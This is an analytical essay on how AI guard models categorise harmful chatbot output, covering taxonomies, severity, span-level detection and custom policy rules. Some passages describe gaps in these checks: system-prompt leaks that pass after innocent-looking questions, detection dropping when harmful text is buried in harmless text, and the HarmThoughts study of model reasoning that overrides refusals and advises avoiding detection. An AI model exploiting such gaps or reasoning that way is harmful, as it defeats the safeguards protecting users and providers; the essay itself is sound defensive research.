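GLiGuard defines misinformation as "demonstrably false claims presented as fact", so a checker has to know what is true to apply the definition. Annotators using the MLCommons standard mostly don't need to know this. They do for defamation, which requires a statement to be verifiably false, but for medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues tell them to ignore accuracy and look for a disclaimer.

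This makes the advice category easy to apply, but it gives odd results. "Stop taking your heart tablets until the rash clears" is a violation because the pharmacy's assistant gave no disclaimer. With "I may be wrong, so please check with your doctor" anywhere in the reply, the answer would be acceptable, though the patient would be in nearly as much danger. Even an answer that gives the correct time and place to vote violates the standard if it has neither a disclaimer nor a link to an official source.

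Even within MLCommons, the treatment of elections is unsettled. The 12 hazards include electoral advice, but elections also have an extra hazard, S13. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* leaves out elections and disinformation because that part of the standard is still unstable.

The same code can refer to different categories in different lists. In NVIDIA's list, S13 is "Needs Caution" and S6 is suicide, while MLCommons uses S6 for specialised advice. If a provider stored only the codes and then switched from a guard model that uses the MLCommons list to one that uses NVIDIA's, its old records of bad financial tips would appear to be records of suicidal content.

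Three other kinds of violation are mostly missing from the public lists, although a provider may care about them more than about nerve gas.

Unsupported claims are statements that the documents given to a chatbot don't back up. Suppose a pharmacy gives its chatbot a document listing its opening hours, and the chatbot gets them wrong. This mistake falls outside the core harm categories, and a checker could find it only by comparing the answer with the document. IBM's Granite Guardian is an exception among guard models because, as Stepanov and Smechov note, it checks whether answers are grounded in retrieved documents as well as checking for the usual harms.

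Several lists include leaked secrets and system instructions (the hidden text in which a provider tells a chatbot how to behave), but as attacks. GLiGuard has a label for attempts to extract them in its task for classifying users' prompts, and GLiNER Guard has a similar label among those for attacks. Neither has a harm category for an answer that recites the instructions, so a leak that follows an innocent-looking question could pass both checks. The MLCommons privacy category covers log-in details, but only as information about a person, so it would not cover a company's own access key.

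A company's own rules can't appear on a public list. The pharmacy may forbid its assistant to recommend a rival shop, promise a refund or discuss politics. GLiGuard's "Other" category is meant to include harms specific to one service, but the word "other" doesn't identify the pharmacy's rivals. The provider has to write its own label, which a guard model that takes labels as input will at least accept.

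### One threat, four places

Even when two lists cover the same harm, they may put it in different places. Take the blackmail message from GLiNER Guard's documentation, which demands $500 and threatens to leak the reader's photos. If a chatbot wrote it for a user, the natural place for it in each taxonomy would be:

| Taxonomy | Category |
|---|---|
| MLCommons | Nonviolent crimes, which include threats and intimidation |
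| Aegis 2.0 and NVIDIA | Threat |
| Opir | Toxicity, then threats and intimidation, then blackmail threats |
| GLiNER Guard | Sextortion, if the photos are intimate |

Depending on the category list, the same message may count as a crime, a threat, toxic language or a sexual offence. The category for illegal gun making also varies. MLCommons counts it as a nonviolent crime, whereas GLiGuard has a single category for violence and weapons. A provider that compared the number of "violence" flags from two guard models could find a large difference caused entirely by how their lists define the category.

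The working group behind the 2024 MLCommons list tried to make its categories mutually exclusive. The guidance for the current benchmark requires annotators to decide only whether an answer is unacceptable under any hazard, not which one. That is enough for grading a chatbot, but a provider that masks personal data but blocks threats needs to know the category.

Aegis 2.0 allows several categories for the same text, and its method for labelling answers tends to add more. Three language models judged each answer in a conversation that people had marked unsafe. The majority decided the verdict, but the answer received every category that at least one model named. A guard trained on these labels may therefore learn to assign categories that only one model would name.

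### Law and choice

Some categories have a basis in law, though it seldom has the same boundaries as the category.

Child sexual abuse material is the category with the firmest legal basis. In the United States, section 2252A of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to distribute or possess child pornography, and section 2258A requires online providers to report apparent cases they learn of. But section 2256 defines child pornography as a visual depiction, while the MLCommons category also covers written descriptions. The category therefore goes beyond these provisions for a chatbot that produces only text, though other laws, such as those on obscenity, may still apply.

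For privacy, the law can be stricter than the taxonomy. Article 4 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and Article 6 requires a legal ground for processing it. A customer's phone number is personal data under this definition, but it is a violation under the MLCommons standard only if it is sensitive, non-public and could undermine the customer's security. People could disagree about whether a phone number meets those conditions.

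Whether a passage infringes copyright depends on facts outside the answer. Section 106 of Title 17 of the US Code gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to reproduce it. Section 107 permits fair use for purposes such as criticism or teaching, so reproducing the same paragraph from a novel may be lawful in one answer and unlawful in another.

The hate category is based on law in some countries and on providers' own policies in others. Section 130 of the German Criminal Code punishes incitement to hatred against national, racial, religious or ethnic groups. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that the government may not ban speech merely because it expresses offensive ideas. An American company can still forbid its chatbot to produce such speech, and the large providers do restrict it, mostly by choice.

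Self-harm and regulated advice have narrower legal bases. In England and Wales, section 2 of the Suicide Act 1961 makes it an offence to do something capable of encouraging or assisting suicide, if the person intends to encourage or assist it. A guard model can detect encouraging text but not the intention behind it. Section 19 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 bars anyone without authorisation or an exemption from carrying on a regulated financial activity. It has no exception for disclaimers, so an answer with a disclaimer could satisfy MLCommons and still create a legal problem for the company.

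Whether to flag profanity, insults, erotica for adults and remarks about competitors is mainly a matter of choice rather than law. The same is true of NVIDIA's "Immoral/Unethical" category, which is so broad that reviewers could easily disagree about which answers belong in it. OpenAI's usage policies also go beyond the law, for example by prohibiting academic dishonesty.

The distinction matters when a provider sets thresholds and responds to flags. A pharmacy can choose to tolerate an occasional insult like "idiot" in a model's output, but it has less freedom to tolerate output that reveals customers' phone numbers.

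### Severity

A category gives the kind of harm but not how bad it is. "Crime" covers a stolen bicycle and a stolen pension fund. *PKU-SafeRLHF* adds three levels of severity, based on how many people the harm affects and what it would take to repair it:

| Level | Who is affected | Response needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Individuals, briefly and slightly | None from outside |
| Moderate | Individuals, possibly severely, or groups to a limited extent | Government or professional help |
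| Severe | Groups, widely and for a long time | National or international resources |

The researchers drew on film and video-game ratings, emergency management and Anthropic's policy for increasingly capable models, among other sources. On their scale, the insult in the pharmacy's reply would be minor. The advice about heart tablets could kill the patient, yet it would normally be moderate, because the highest level is for harm to groups. This makes sense for ranking the dangers of AI to society, but a pharmacy would probably want a scale that puts a patient's death at the top.

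Severity is also easy to confuse with a model's score. In the pharmacy's reply, the insult scored higher than the far more dangerous medical advice, so a single threshold for all categories could flag the insult and miss the advice. *PKU-SafeRLHF* avoids this confusion by giving each question-answer pair a severity level as well as harm categories.

The three MLCommons groups (physical, nonphysical and contextual) are not levels of severity either. Fraud, which is nonphysical, can ruin thousands of people and so do more harm than a minor physical assault.

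### Texts that are neither safe nor unsafe

Annotators often disagree about whether a text is unsafe. For Aegis 2.0, they agreed about 74% of the time, after regular audits and discussions with the researchers. One way to handle disputed texts is to give them their own class.

Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba, has a "controversial" class between safe and unsafe. The instructions printed in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) define a controversial answer as one that isn't explicitly harmful but "could become risky or offensive depending on context or audience". They define a controversial user prompt as one that doesn't explicitly contain prohibited content, but whose intent, context or possible answers could be misinterpreted.

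The controversial class is for answers whose safety depends on the setting, rather than answers that are moderately harmful. A frank answer about recreational drugs, for example, might suit a clinic but not a school. Using the same model, the school could treat controversial answers as unsafe and the clinic could treat them as safe. But because one class covers every kind of disagreement, a provider that is strict about drugs and relaxed about politics would also have to look at the safety category.

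The "Needs Caution" category in Aegis 2.0 originally had a similar purpose. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues introduced it so that annotators wouldn't have to call uncertain texts unsafe, and they expected each provider to decide whether to block such texts. NVIDIA's decoder guard partly defeats this purpose. Its instructions list "Needs Caution" among the "unsafe content categories", and the model returns categories only if it has judged the prompt or the answer unsafe.

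The MLCommons benchmark has no label between safe and unsafe. Annotators should assume benign intent when a text is truly ambiguous, and pass it on for another review if they still can't decide. This suits a benchmark, which has to produce a grade, but a live service may not have anyone to do that review.

### Labels for harmless texts

Most of the labels so far describe violations, but Opir's list also has a "safe and benign" branch, with 4 middle categories and 24 leaf labels. This branch covers texts that resemble violations, including counterspeech, harm prevention, defensive cybersecurity and general medical information. Counterspeech opposes hatred and often has to quote or describe what it opposes. For example, an answer that explains why a slur is offensive may contain the slur.

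A label such as "counterspeech" records why a harmless answer contains alarming words, whereas GLiGuard's "benign" and GLiNER Guard's "none" record only that nothing is wrong. In principle, the more specific label gives the model a particular kind of content to recognise and lets a reviewer see why the answer passed. It also gives developers a category for which to collect harmless training examples, as Stepanov and Smechov did.

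The evidence that this works is mixed. Stepanov and Smechov tested how well the models categorised harmless prompts that look dangerous, using two benchmarks, XSTest (which also contains some harmful prompts) and OR-Bench:

| Test | Opir, large | GLiGuard | GLiNER Guard Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 94.4% | 83.4% | 67.3% |
| OR-Bench, main set | 50.3% | 72.5% | 32.0% |
| OR-Bench, hard set | 32.7% | 53.5% | 4.8% |

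Opir did best on XSTest, but GLiGuard, which has a single benign label, scored about 20 points higher than Opir on OR-Bench. Stepanov and Smechov suggest that Opir may have spread the harmless prompts over its many benign and sensitive categories, which the scoring counted as errors. They also suspect that GLiGuard was trained on similar prompts, although the GLiGuard paper names only WildGuard's training set. The models differ in many other ways, so the results can't isolate the effect of the benign labels. The tests also used only prompts, not answers.

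Providers that use benign labels also have to decide in advance what to do when a text gets both a benign and a harmful label. Opir can return several labels for the same text, so an answer that quotes a slur to condemn it might correctly get both "counterspeech" and a label for slurs. The benign label has no effect if the harmful one always takes precedence. But if the benign label always overrides the harmful one, an abusive answer could go unflagged because it includes a sentence against hatred, much as GLiGuard can miss dangerous advice in an answer that starts with a refusal. Either rule would work better if each label applied to its own passage, but Opir assigns both to the whole text.

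## Which categories can be tied to a passage

A label can only be tied to a passage if the passage contains the evidence for it. For some safety categories a few words are enough. For others, a checker has to read a longer passage, look outside the answer or notice that something is missing:

| What the checker must see | Categories | What a span can mark |
|---|---|---|
| A few words | Card numbers, access keys, slurs | The item itself |
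| A whole passage | Instructions, threats, hate without slurs | One or more sentences |
| Something outside the answer | Misinformation, copyright, unsupported claims, advice to a particular user | The claim, once the checker has the missing information |
| The absence of something | Missing warnings and disclaimers | Nothing |

Existing tools roughly follow this division. *Guardrails*, a catalogue from Mozilla.ai, lists 17 tools for content safety, only one of which advertises span output. It also lists one dedicated tool for personal data and one for unsupported claims, and both advertise span output.

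### A few words

Card numbers are the simplest category to tie to a passage. The last digit is a checksum of the others, so a program can recognise a likely card number without understanding the text. However, it can't always tell from the digits whether including the number breaks a rule. For example, 4111 1111 1111 1111 passes the checksum but belongs to nobody. Payment companies publish it for testing, and an answer about building a checkout page may properly include it.

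Finding a slur does less to settle whether a passage is unsafe, because the verdict depends on how the answer uses it. For example, an answer to a student's question about how newspapers described immigrants in the 1850s might quote a headline that contains a slur. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has a similar example about propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites". An answer may quote a line from a 1930s leaflet if it identifies the line as propaganda and explains why it is dehumanising, but quoting the line and adding only that it was a common slogan is a violation.

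A span detector would mark the same words in both answers, because the answers differ in the sentences around those words. A label like "slur" is safer than "hate", because the word is a slur in either answer and the framing determines whether the answer is hateful.

Current guard models often react to a slur regardless of how it is used. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose models on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the targeted communities had judged whether each post used the slur to demean or in a reclaimed sense, such as pride or camaraderie. The models' agreement with the majority judgment ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. WildGuard in effect detected only the words themselves, flagging every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one.

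The comparison is a little unfair to the models. The judges assumed that the writer belonged to the community in question, which is often unclear from a post. WildGuard was also built to check conversations with chatbots. A chatbot doesn't belong to any such community, so reclaimed slurs are probably rare in its answers. Quotations and discussions of slurs are more likely, and they cause the same difficulty.

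### A whole passage

A chatbot might tell a user how to get into a flatmate's streaming account: "Click 'Forgot password', ask for the code by text message, and borrow her phone for a minute." Each step is ordinary, but together they are a break-in. A threat can also contain no alarming words, such as "It would be a shame if your boss saw these photos". A model can mark both, but it has to mark the full sentence. The password advice is 17 words long, longer than any span GLiNER Guard was trained on.

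Hate expressed without slurs also belongs here. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, covers both slurs that the services wrongly flag when the writer meant no hate and implied hate that they miss.

In longer passages, the role of one sentence can depend on another some distance away. The best evidence on this comes from reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a request before answering. Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarmThoughts*, collected 1,018 traces in which four open models had at least partly gone along with a harmful request. The traces contain 56,931 sentences, and each has one of 16 labels for what it contributes:

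| Group | Behaviours | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling safety | Overriding a refusal; recasting the request as permissible; adding a disclaimer while complying | 2.9% |
| Enabling compliance | Assuming a benign motive; adopting a persona | 2.1% |
| Executing harm | Breaking the task into steps; supplying harmful knowledge; checking its accuracy; working around obstacles | 60.5% |
| Concealing harm | Advising how to avoid detection | 3.5% |
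| Preserving safety | Noting a risk; offering a safer alternative; citing a law or rule | 8.5% |
| Neutral | Examining the user's intent; weighing ethics; filler | 22.6% |

These labels describe a sentence's function, not its subject, so "supplying harmful knowledge" could apply to a sentence about drugs or fraud. The function sometimes depends on what comes next. "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" counts as noting a risk if a refusal follows, but as an empty disclaimer if harmful instructions follow.

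Detectors found the 16 labels difficult. The scores below are macro F1, averaged here over all 16:

| Detector | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a few examples | 56.2% |
| Best classifier on a model's internal activations | 50.1% |
| RoBERTa, a fine-tuned encoder | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o, given a few examples | 40.9% |

The methods that read a model's activations scored roughly 70% to 85% when they only had to separate harmful sentences from the rest, and 25% to 50% on all 16 labels. This is fairly encouraging for flagging, because a provider usually needs to know which sentences are harmful, but not whether a sentence breaks a task into steps or works around an obstacle.

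Part of the difficulty comes from the test. The detectors classified each sentence without its context, so they couldn't distinguish an honest legal warning from an empty one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full dataset with the whole trace as input. People labelled only 691 sentences, with good agreement. To validate Claude's labels, Kakkar and colleagues compared how often each label occurred in the two sets, which doesn't show whether the label on any particular sentence is right.

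Harm often seems to start abruptly in the reasoning traces that Kakkar and colleagues studied, although they describe it as unfolding gradually. In 70% of the traces that reached harmful execution, the five sentences before it contained no safety language and no attempt to disable safety or justify compliance. An abrupt start helps a span detector by giving the harmful passage a clear beginning. Final answers may differ because they contain less deliberation than reasoning traces.

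### Something outside the answer

OpenAI allows a model to calculate the volume of a sphere with a radius of one metre, about 4.19 cubic metres, when a user asks about a spherical bomb without suggesting any plan to build one. The same calculation is a violation if the user wants to know how much explosive to buy. A reader can't tell which case applies from the answer alone.

Translation is harder because people disagree about the rule. OpenAI lets its models translate, summarise or reformat restricted or sensitive text that a user has supplied, because the user already has it. In its examples, which are mild, the model translates into German a question about where to buy cannabis, and turns an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. The model may not add new harmful material or correct dangerous instructions. These rules date from October 2025. OpenAI revised the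 document containing them in August 2026, but the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* doesn't mention these rules.

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) takes the opposite view. Chu, Qu and colleagues expect a model to refuse material that could harm the public, as a code of ethics requires professional translators to do. They gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts along with ordinary tasks. When the task was translation, the models produced harmful output for 51% of the texts on average. Some of those translations might be acceptable under OpenAI's rule.

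A guard that reads only the answer would return the same spans under either rule. To apply OpenAI's rule, it also needs the user's message. For the alumni spreadsheet, a program could search the directory for each phone number. But a translated passage shares few words with its source, so the guard would need a model that can match sentences across languages.

Identifying an unsupported claim requires a source document, which the provider often has. If a pharmacy's page gives the closing time as six and its chatbot writes "We're open until eight", "until eight" is almost as easy to mark as a name. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) observe in *CORTEX* that in long answers based on retrieved documents, unsupported content often sits in short stretches, so it is well suited to being marked as spans. Their detector measures how strongly the documents influenced each token, on the theory that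 a supported token should depend on them more than an unsupported one.

Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to find such passages. It reads the documents and the answer, writes out its reasoning and then quotes the unsupported parts. Its training reward was the F1 score of the quoted spans. When it did badly, a larger model, used only during training, often pointed out the faulty step and asked a guiding question without giving away the correct answer.

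They tested it on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the unsupported spans. The span scores count overlapping characters:

| Detector | Span precision | Span recall | Span F1 | Whole-answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOPO | 67.3% | 59.8% | 63.3% | 84.8% |
| LettuceDetect-Large, an encoder | 64.9% | 54.0% | 58.9% | 79.2% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 63.2% | 51.8% | not given |
| GPT-5 | 30.7% | 71.1% | 42.9% | not given |

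The documents make it possible to locate unsupported text, but doing so is still hard. About a third of the text that SOPO marked was supported, and it missed 40% of the unsupported text, including more than half in summaries. Deciding whether an answer had any unsupported claim was much easier than finding the claim. GPT-5, a general model from 2025, found more of the unsupported text but also marked far too much supported text. The encoder came within five points of SOPO, which is encouraging for providers that want a fast checker.

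The detector also checks only whether the source supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. If the pharmacy's page lists the wrong closing time, the detector will flag a correct answer and pass one that repeats the error.

In principle, the same approach works for the other categories that depend on outside information, but the references are harder to obtain. A copyright checker needs a collection of protected texts, and even then can't determine whether a quotation is fair use. A misinformation checker needs a reliable source on every subject users might raise. A checker would also need the patient's medical record to judge whether "Stop taking your heart tablets" is unsafe. A pharmacy might have that record, but a general chatbot would not.

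### Something missing

Some answers break a rule by leaving something out. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user on a video call asks how to use a chainsaw for the first time, and the unacceptable answer is "Just pick it up and start cutting!" A model could mark the whole sentence, but the fault is the lack of safety directions. Similarly, the pharmacy's assistant might write "Take two tablets every four hours" without mentioning the daily maximum, and the missing limit has no start or end position to mark.

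Under the MLCommons disclaimer rule, finding violations in the specialised advice category means checking for a missing disclaimer, so an extraction model can help only indirectly. A provider could give it the labels "medical advice" and "disclaimer", and flag any answer with advice but no disclaimer. The provider would then wrongly flag answers whose disclaimers the model missed. If the model recognised 90% of disclaimers, that would be about 100 of every 1,000 answers that had both advice and a disclaimer. The reviewer would see the advice highlighted, which is where the disclaimer belongs.

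An output that contains a warning can still be unacceptable. OpenAI treats a recruitment pamphlet for a terrorist group as a violation even with a disclaimer. It also rejects an answer that only recommends professional guidance to a user asking about holding a kitchen knife, because the answer doesn't help.

### Parts and wholes

A more general objection to marking spans is that harm belongs to the whole answer and not to its parts. For example, an answer about a private person might mention early on that she works at the town library, later that she locks up alone on Thursdays, and near the end that she parks behind the building. None of these facts is alarming by itself, and a neighbour might know all three, but a stalker could use them together to work out where to wait. A model that marks one of these sentences as harmful seems to misjudge that sentence, but if it marks none, it misses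 the harm.

A marked span can be evidence for a verdict on the answer without being harmful in itself, which the objection overlooks. With the three facts highlighted, a reviewer can see the problem in seconds, even though no single fact would justify the flag. A reasonable test is whether someone who read only the marked passages, plus any reference text, would reach the same verdict. The three facts together pass this test, although the sentence about her job would fail on its own.

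Under this reply, a flag means only that the span helps to show a violation, not that the span contains it. Showing the violation may also take several spans together, and GLiNER's output doesn't link spans to each other. GLiNER2's structured extraction might help link them.

Judging an answer only as a whole can miss a harmful passage within it. When Chu and colleagues mixed harmful text with longer harmless text, the detection rate of four safety checkers fell by at least 25 percentage points, although the harmful text was no less harmful. For an answer like that, judging the passage itself is more accurate than judging the whole.

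The objection therefore hardly applies to access keys, threats or instructions, because a reader can usually tell from the marked passage alone that the flag is correct. It also doesn't apply to unsupported claims if the reader has the document, or to copied text if the reader has the original, though having the original doesn't settle whether the copying is fair use.

For some categories, no selection of passages would convince a reader that the output is unsafe. Missing warnings are the clearest case. One-sidedness is another, since an answer about an election could contain five true statements in favour of one candidate and nothing about the other. Bias may not show even in a complete answer. If a chatbot suggests nursing to women and engineering to men with the same qualifications, each reply looks like sensible career advice, and a provider could detect the bias only by comparing many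 conversations.

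## Adding a category without retraining

A provider with a rule of its own, such as a pharmacy's ban on mentioning rival shops, can type it as a new label in a guard model that takes labels as input. Developers describe such changes as possible "without retraining", a phrase that can mean three things:

- Choosing a subset: the provider uses only some of the labels from training, for example by leaving out "copyright violation".
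- Rewording: the provider gives a trained category a new name or definition, such as "advice that only a doctor should give" instead of "regulated advice".
- Adding: the provider asks for something that no training label covered, such as mentions of a competitor.

The input format allows all three, but a model that handles a shorter list of familiar labels well can still give meaningless scores for a new label.

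### What the developers claim

Zaratiana and colleagues claim only that GLiGuard's users can choose a subset of its tasks and labels. They write that users can combine "supported" tasks and labels, and they leave tests on other sets of categories to future work. During training, they dropped each label with a probability of 15% and each whole task with a probability of 5%. The complete list of 15 harm labels therefore appeared only about 9% of the time (0.85¹⁵), so the model should cope with a subset.

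Minko and colleagues recommend Omni, the largest version of GLiNER Guard, for custom policy categories, and the compact versions for fixed lists. They also recommend the compact bi-encoder for label lists that change often, but this is sound only if all the labels come from the training data, because the bi-encoder did very badly on new labels in their tests.

Stepanov and Smechov make the broadest claim. They write that Opir's design supports zero-shot classification over "arbitrary safety taxonomies".

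| Model | Choosing a subset | Rewording | Adding a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | Claimed, with training to match | No claim | Left to future work |
| GLiNER Guard, compact versions | Possible, but designed for a fixed list | No test | Very poor results outside safety |
| GLiNER Guard Omni | Possible | No test | Recommended, with indirect evidence |
| Opir | Claimed, with training to match | Trained with synonyms and descriptions | Claimed, with tests on other category lists |

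### Labels from outside safety

Minko and colleagues tested their models on three tasks unrelated to safety. In SST-2, the model decides whether a sentence is positive or negative. In Banking77, it matches a bank customer's query to one of 77 intents, such as reporting a lost card. In CrossNER, it finds names and other entities in texts on five subjects, from music to politics.

| Model | SST-2 accuracy | Banking77 accuracy | CrossNER F1 |
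|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 78% | 59.9% |
| DeBERTa-v3 classifier | 92% | 42% | not given |
| GLiClass | 90% | 21% | not given |
| GLiNER2 | 86% | 70% | 59.0% |
| GLiNER Guard Omni | 74% | 59% | 51.4% |
| GLiNER Guard, joint encoder | 62% | 8% | 13.6% |
| GLiNER Guard, bi-encoder | 50% | 1% | 14.7% |

Random guessing would score about 50% on SST-2 and 1.3% on Banking77, so the bi-encoder did no better than chance on either. The joint encoder was only slightly better.

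The compact models probably never had the ability to use new labels, because HiveTrace trained them from scratch on safety data, without the general training that GLiNER2 had. Omni started from GLiNER2, so it is a better test of what safety training does to a flexible model. It scored 12 points lower than GLiNER2 on SST-2, 11 lower on Banking77 and 8 lower on CrossNER. Some of the gap may have existed before the safety training, because Omni started from the multilingual version, while the GLiNER2 scores seem to belong to the original English model, whose paper reports the same 59.0%.

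Safety training can erode this ability because the same weights turn every label into a vector. Training adjusts those weights to reduce the loss on a few dozen labels that recur in hundreds of thousands of examples. The loss doesn't measure performance on other labels, such as "lost card" or "mentions a competitor", so an update can make their vectors worse without increasing the loss. If "unsafe" always appears with the same kinds of text, the model can also reduce its loss by treating the word as an arbitrary code for them, without using its meaning. According to *SingGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard for text and images, guards with fixed categories often learn this kind of shortcut, so putting a new policy in the prompt may not change their verdicts.

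Scores on sentiment and banking intents are only indirect evidence of how well a model will detect a new harm category. The subject of a short query usually makes its intent clear, whereas "encourages self-harm" depends on what an answer does, perhaps over several sentences. Every text in SST-2 and Banking77 has exactly one correct label, but a new safety category is absent from most answers. Banking77 is harder in one respect, because the model has to separate 77 similar labels, while a provider may be adding only one. I would therefore trust the low scores more than the high ones.

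Stepanov and Smechov's tests come closer, because their labels are harms. One of their benchmarks, JailbreakBench, covers 100 harmful behaviours, and none of the three papers lists it as training data. The models' accuracy at choosing the right label was:

| Labels | GLiGuard | Opir, large | Opir, multilingual | GLiNER Guard Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific behaviours | 5.9% | 25.8% | 71.2% | 72.2% |
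| Broader categories | 20.4% | 41.8% | 59.4% | 46.9% |

Omni and the multilingual Opir can evidently use harm labels from an unfamiliar list. But most of the harms on that list are familiar ones under other names, so the test measures how well the models handle reworded labels as much as how well they handle new categories. The test texts are also prompts, and Omni was far worse at categorising answers.

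### Training that keeps labels flexible

Developers can alter the training examples so that a model has to pay attention to its labels:

| Step | Change to the training data | Intended effect | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | Put the labels in random order | A label's position stops mattering | GLiGuard, Opir |
| Dropping | Remove some labels | The model works with shorter lists | GLiGuard, Opir |
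| Random labels | Add labels from other examples | Irrelevant labels get low scores | Opir |
| Synonyms | Replace a label with another word for it | The meaning matters more than the exact word | Opir |
| Descriptions | Add a definition to a label | The model can use a longer explanation | Opir |
| Examples | Insert one or two labeled texts | The model can use examples in its input | Opir |
| Replay | Mix in general, non-safety data | General classification ability survives | Opir |

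Shuffling and dropping mainly help with choosing a subset, while synonyms and descriptions help with rewording. Replay and random labels are the most relevant to new categories, because they expose the model to a wider range of labels during safety training. Stepanov and Smechov don't report results without these steps, so it is unclear how much each one helps.

Their code also has an optional setting for providers who fine-tune Opir on their own policies, which suggests that they expect some new categories to need retraining after all. The setting, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks:

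L = L_new + (λ / 2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_new is the loss on the new examples, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value before fine-tuning, and Fᵢ estimates how much the earlier tasks depend on it. Stepanov and Smechov set λ to 100. Moving a weight by 0.1 then adds 0.5 to the loss if Fᵢ is 1, but only 0.005 if Fᵢ is 0.01, so fine-tuning mostly changes the weights that the old categories depend on least.

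A synonym leaves the correct verdict unchanged, so a model can still do well by recognising the text alone. The training data for *SingGuard* prevent this by showing the same text under several policies, with a correct label that depends on the policy. If one policy bans gambling tips and another allows them, a model that ignores the policy will get one of the verdicts wrong. This seems the most direct way to teach a model to apply a new rule, and nothing about it requires a decoder, but none of the encoder guards' papers describes using it.

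A model with fixed outputs needs training before it can accept any new label. A developer called latence replaced the output layer of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which has eight fixed types, with GLiNER's, then trained the new model on general entities and personal data. It is an early version without benchmark results. In its published example, the model is given the label "google_gaid", an advertising identifier, and mistakenly marks "subpub_abc123", the name of a publisher. It marks none of the real identifiers further down, although the input may have been cut off before them.

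### Guards that apply a written policy

With some decoder guards, a provider can write a policy in ordinary language and include it in the model's instructions. Unlike a label, such a policy can make exceptions, rank conflicting rules, or set conditions, such as allowing refunds only within 60 days of purchase. It can also permit content that a guard would normally flag, such as anatomical terms in a medical service.

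OpenAI trained two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, to reason through a policy before giving a verdict. *Performance and baseline evaluations*, OpenAI's 2025 report on the two models, describes a test that gave them several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if the model was right about every policy. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of the texts and the smaller one on 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the general models from which OpenAI built them. Under this strict scoring, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies would score only 47%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies or state whether they were new to the models, so the test provides little evidence about unseen rules.

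Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) ran a clearer test in *DynaGuard*. They wrote about 500 rules, such as "Do not give discounts", expanded them to 5,000 with the help of language models, and combined these into 40,000 policies. They then trained the DynaGuard models, which have up to 8 billion parameters, to judge whether a chatbot had broken a policy. None of the rules in their 543 test examples appeared in training. On this test set, called DynaBench, the largest DynaGuard model had an F1 of 73.1%, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini, 20.9% for WildGuard and 13.1% for LlamaGuard 3. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older guards. LlamaGuard, for example, was given the whole policy as one custom category called "Policy Violations".

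A separate experiment isolates the effect of the training data. Hoover and colleagues trained the same general model, Qwen3-4B, on different mixtures:

| Training data | F1 on WildGuard (familiar harms) | F1 on DynaBench (new rules) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 26.7% |
| Safety datasets | 79.6% | 33.3% |
| Policies | 68.0% | 75.4% |
| Half of each | 77.2% | 66.7% |
| Half of each, with more examples | 74.5% | 71.8% |

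Safety training nearly doubled the score on familiar harms but barely helped with new rules. It didn't make the model worse at applying new rules, but the untrained model was already poor at this. Training on policies helped with both, even though the policies contained no safety taxonomy. A provider that expects to add its own categories therefore seems likely to gain more from training on varied rules than on more examples of the usual harms.

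Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, also varied the policies during training. They used 19 taxonomies with 167 policies in total, and showed the model a different selection from the relevant taxonomy each time. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for choosing both the right verdict and the right category. They tested it on four datasets with taxonomies that were not in the training data:

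| Model | Accuracy, safe or unsafe | Accuracy, category |
|---|---|---|
| GSPR, built on Qwen3-8B | 93.1% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 92.7% | 76.5% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 91.3% | 77.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 90.7% | 47.4% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 91.8% | 6.0% |

LlamaGuard 3 could separate safe texts from unsafe ones but could not label them with the new categories, because its output format is fixed. GSPR performs only slightly better than plain Qwen3-8B, so much of the ability to apply a new list seems to come from the general model. The same training helped an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, much more, raising its score on categories from 54.5% to 79.7%. The new taxonomies cover mostly familiar harms, so the results are better evidence of how models handle reworded categories than of how they handle rules like the pharmacy's.

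*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard with 28 built-in categories. In the instructions, a provider can broaden or narrow these categories or add new ones. To prepare the guard for such changes, its training used rules that a language model wrote for existing examples, some defining a new category and others broadening an old one. The guard outputs its verdict as the first token and the explanation is optional, so a provider can add a rule and still get a verdict without waiting for a long chain of reasoning.

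Although gpt-oss-safeguard is flexible, OpenAI acknowledges that it takes a lot of time and computing power, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. The company uses small classifiers to select which texts its internal version of the model should check.

### One category, written three ways

Suppose the pharmacy's main rival is a shop called Brightwell. The simplest option is to give an extraction model the bare label "competitor". This label is difficult because it describes a company's relationship to the pharmacy rather than a kind of company. The model might mark every company, including the makers of the medicines.

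GLiNER2 also accepts a description with each label, which can supply the missing information:

> competitor: a shop other than ours that sells medicines, such as Brightwell

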